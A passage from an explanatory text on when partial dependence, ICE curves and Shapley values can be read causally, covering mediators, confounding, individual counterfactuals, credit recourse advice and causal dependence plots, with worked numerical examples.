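| Total effect if a hidden variable causes both | 1 | 2 |

x1, x2 and Y have the same distribution in all three situations, so the model, its curves and its Shapley values are also the same. Collecting more cases would not help tell the situations apart. If either feature causes the other, one of the two partial dependence curves does not show a total effect, even though the model is perfect.

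The effect of x1 could even be zero. If x1 is an exact reading of a hidden cause, as a thermometer reading is of temperature, changing the reading does not change the outcome.

Causal discovery algorithms try to infer the direction of effects from data, often by testing which variables become independent once others are known. They would find no such independence in this example, because every pair of variables is directly related. *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026) explains that when several causal models fit the same data but imply different effects, the data do not determine a single value. An analyst can still report the set of effects compatible with the data and the assumptions, which is called partial identification. In this example, an analyst who assumes that one of the three situations in the table holds can conclude that the effect of x1 is either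 1 or 2.6.

The total and direct effects can also have opposite signs. In the Boston data, house prices tend to rise with distance from the city's employment centres, but a random forest's ICE curves fall with distance, mainly close to the centres. Zhao and Hastie interpret the rise as the total effect, since central districts may have more crime, and the fall as the direct effect of distance with everything else equal. They justify the first interpretation by arguing that no other feature is likely to cause a district's location. This isn't quite enough, because an unrecorded influence such as the coastline could affect both location and price.

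### How the choice of columns changes the answer

Simulations by Vowels show how much an explanation can depend on which consequences of a feature are in the table. The data have 10,000 cases, eight features and an outcome Y. The feature of interest, X, affects Y only through a mediator D:

D = −2·X + noise,

Y = 2·K − D + noise.

The total effect of X on Y is therefore (−2) × (−1) = 2, and their correlation is 0.92. K also causes Y and shares a common cause with X. The mediator D causes feature G, and the outcome Y causes feature H.

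Vowels trained a linear regression, a random forest and a neural network on the standardised data. He measured importance by coefficients for the regression, Shapley values for the neural network, and both Shapley values and a built-in measure for the forest. He then removed columns and repeated the analysis. His equations determine the slopes of the effect curves, which he did not draw. The last column of the table gives the slope of the partial dependence on X, in the original units, for a model that equals the true regression.

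| Columns removed | Important in linear regression and neural network | Important in random forest | Slope for X |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | K, D and H | H | 0 |
| H | K and D | C and D | 0 |
| H and D | X and G, among others | G | 1 |
| H, D and G | X and K | No predictable pattern | 2 |

With all eight features, every method gives X almost no importance, although X has a large effect on Y, because the mediator D already contains everything about X that helps to predict Y. A flat curve for X would correctly show a direct effect of zero, but a reader looking for ways to change the outcome would wrongly dismiss X. Without D, G still carries some of the same information, so the slope of X's curve is only half the total effect.

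In a comparison data set with eight independent causes of equal strength, all the methods rated the causes about equally. The problem therefore comes from the causal structure, not just the explanation methods. Even an accurate model has this problem. H is an excellent predictor of Y because it is a consequence of Y, but changing H would not change Y.

Vowels recommends causal discovery for exploratory research and tried one algorithm on the same data. The algorithm recovered most of the links but could not determine the direction of some, and it connected one feature to the wrong cause.

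### What a curve shows about one person

Even when a partial dependence curve correctly shows an average effect, the ICE curves behind it may not show what would happen to each person. Goldstein and colleagues describe the altered predictions in the depression trial as counterfactuals that show how the same patient might have responded to the other treatment. This interpretation is more plausible because randomisation removes confounding between treatment and outcome, and because features recorded before treatment cannot be affected by it.

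But a patient's outcome also depends on things the data do not record, which Zhao and Hastie represent with a noise term. A counterfactual for one patient keeps that patient's noise fixed and changes only the treatment, whereas a perfect ICE curve averages over the noise of all patients with the same recorded features.

For example, take 100 patients with identical records, and suppose that 50% would recover with therapy and 60% with a drug. Their shared ICE curve rises by 10 percentage points from therapy to the drug. The same rise would occur if the drug helped 10 patients and harmed none, or if it helped all 50 who would not have recovered with therapy and harmed 40 of the 50 who would have. The trial cannot distinguish these possibilities, because each patient receives only one treatment.

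The curve gives the individual effect if the treatment changes the outcome by the same amount for everyone with the same recorded features. This assumption is much stronger than randomisation, and the trial cannot test it. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) recommends reporting a range when such assumptions are not credible. In the example, the drug helps between 10% and 50% of the patients.

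Randomisation also covers only the treatment. The depression model predicts different treatment effects for married and unmarried patients, but this does not mean that getting married would change a patient's response.

### Advice to applicants and patients

Lenders can use a model to tell rejected applicants what to change. *Interpretable Credit Application Predictions With Counterfactual Explanations* (2018) looks for the smallest change in the inputs that would reverse the decision. An ICE curve can be used to give similar advice about one feature. This advice is correct about the model if the applicant changes only the suggested inputs and the lender keeps the same model.

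In practice, changing one feature often changes others. Suppose the lender uses the score x1 + 2·x2 and approves applicants who score at least 3. An applicant with x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.5 scores 2, so according to her ICE curve she would need to raise x1 by 1. If raising x1 also raises x2 by 0.8 per unit, an increase of about 0.4 is enough. If her way of raising x1 by 1 lowers x2 by 0.5, her score stays at 2. Some changes are impossible by definition. If a table contains income, debt and the ratio of debt to income, income cannot change while the other two stay fixed.

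Changing a feature can also improve the score without improving the outcome. Zhao and Hastie give the example of a teacher who uses students' grades to estimate how many hours they studied. Giving a student extra points raises the estimate but does not change the hours. Similarly, a loan applicant could win approval by changing a feature that is only a sign of financial stability, without becoming more likely to repay.

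This mistake can be dangerous for patients. *E-CatBoost* uses ICE curves to examine how predicted mortality in intensive care changes with each feature, and correctly says that the curves show changes in the prediction. A doctor deciding whether to correct an abnormal measurement needs to know how a particular treatment affects survival. The curves may not show this, because the measurement may be only a symptom and the treatment may have other effects.

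### Causal dependence plots

Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2024), in *Causal Dependence Plots*, propose curves that let the other features respond. The analyst has to supply an explanatory causal model, which consists of a graph of what causes what among the features and equations for the effects. For each case and each grid value v, the method then works as follows:

1. Use the case's observed features to infer its noise terms.
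2. Set the feature of interest to v.
3. Recalculate every feature that depends on it, keeping the noise the same.
4. Record the model's prediction for the resulting case.

In the example where x1 causes x2, the case (1, 0.5) has a noise term of 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3. Setting x1 to 2 changes x2 to 1.6 − 0.3 = 1.3, and the prediction rises from 2 to 4.6. The ICE curve keeps x2 at 0.5 and rises only to 3. If x2 causes x1 instead, x2 stays at 0.5 and both methods give 3.

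Averaging these curves gives a total dependence plot. Loftus and colleagues also define a direct version that resets the affected features to their observed values, and prove that it is identical to an ordinary ICE and partial dependence plot. ICE curves can therefore always be read as direct causal effects on the prediction. Loftus and colleagues emphasise that this does not necessarily hold for the real outcome.

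The distinction also matters for features that a model ignores. In the unused-feature model, f = x1, the partial dependence on x2 is flat. But if x2 causes x1, raising x2 by 1 in the world raises both x1 and the prediction by 0.8. An auditor could use a total dependence plot to look for such indirect influence from a sensitive attribute, even if it is not a model input. The causal argument for interventional Shapley values concerns a different action, changing only the number entered into the model.

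Loftus and colleagues illustrate their method with simulated data on parental income P, school funding F and graduates' salaries S:

F = 2P³ + noise,

S = F − P² + noise.

Raising P from 0 to 1 lowers the expected salary by 1 if funding stays fixed (the direct effect), but raises it by 1 if funding responds (the total effect). A random forest's total dependence plot is close to the true total effect, but the forest's partial dependence curve rises slightly even though the true direct effect is negative. Knowing the correct causal graph therefore does not make up for a model that has learned the wrong function.

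In real data on proteins in human cells, the total dependence plot for the protein PKA shows the predicted level of another protein rising as PKA increases, while partial dependence, ALE and SHAP plots for the same neural network all show an overall decrease. The causal graph came from earlier biological research, with one link chosen to avoid a cycle.

An incorrect causal model can produce a misleading plot. When the analyst is unsure which model is correct, Loftus and colleagues suggest calculating the curves for several plausible models and showing the range. In the salary example, they compare a model in which parental income affects school funding with one in which it does not. The range shows how much the curve depends on that assumption, but its reliability depends on which models are included.

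Other methods require different extra inputs. *Counterfactual explainability and analysis of variance* (2024) proposes an importance measure that requires a causal graph and changes if the graph changes. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (2020) instead tries to learn a graph of interpretable features and the model's prediction, allowing for hidden common causes. It assumes that the prediction does not cause the features and that the independencies in the data reflect the graph. Its conclusions are weaker because it identifies some features only as possible causes of the prediction.

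*FADO* (2026) appears to need no graph from the analyst. It is a pretrained neural network that takes a data table and estimates, for each feature, the difference

E[Y | do(X = b)] − E[Y | do(X = a)].

Networks of this type learn from many simulated data sets, so their causal assumptions come from the choice of simulations. Given the data for Y = x1 + 2·x2, such a network must return the same estimate of x1's effect whether x1 causes x2 or x2 causes x1. If its training minimised squared error and the two cases were equally common in the simulations, the best estimate would be 1.8 per unit, which is wrong in both cases.
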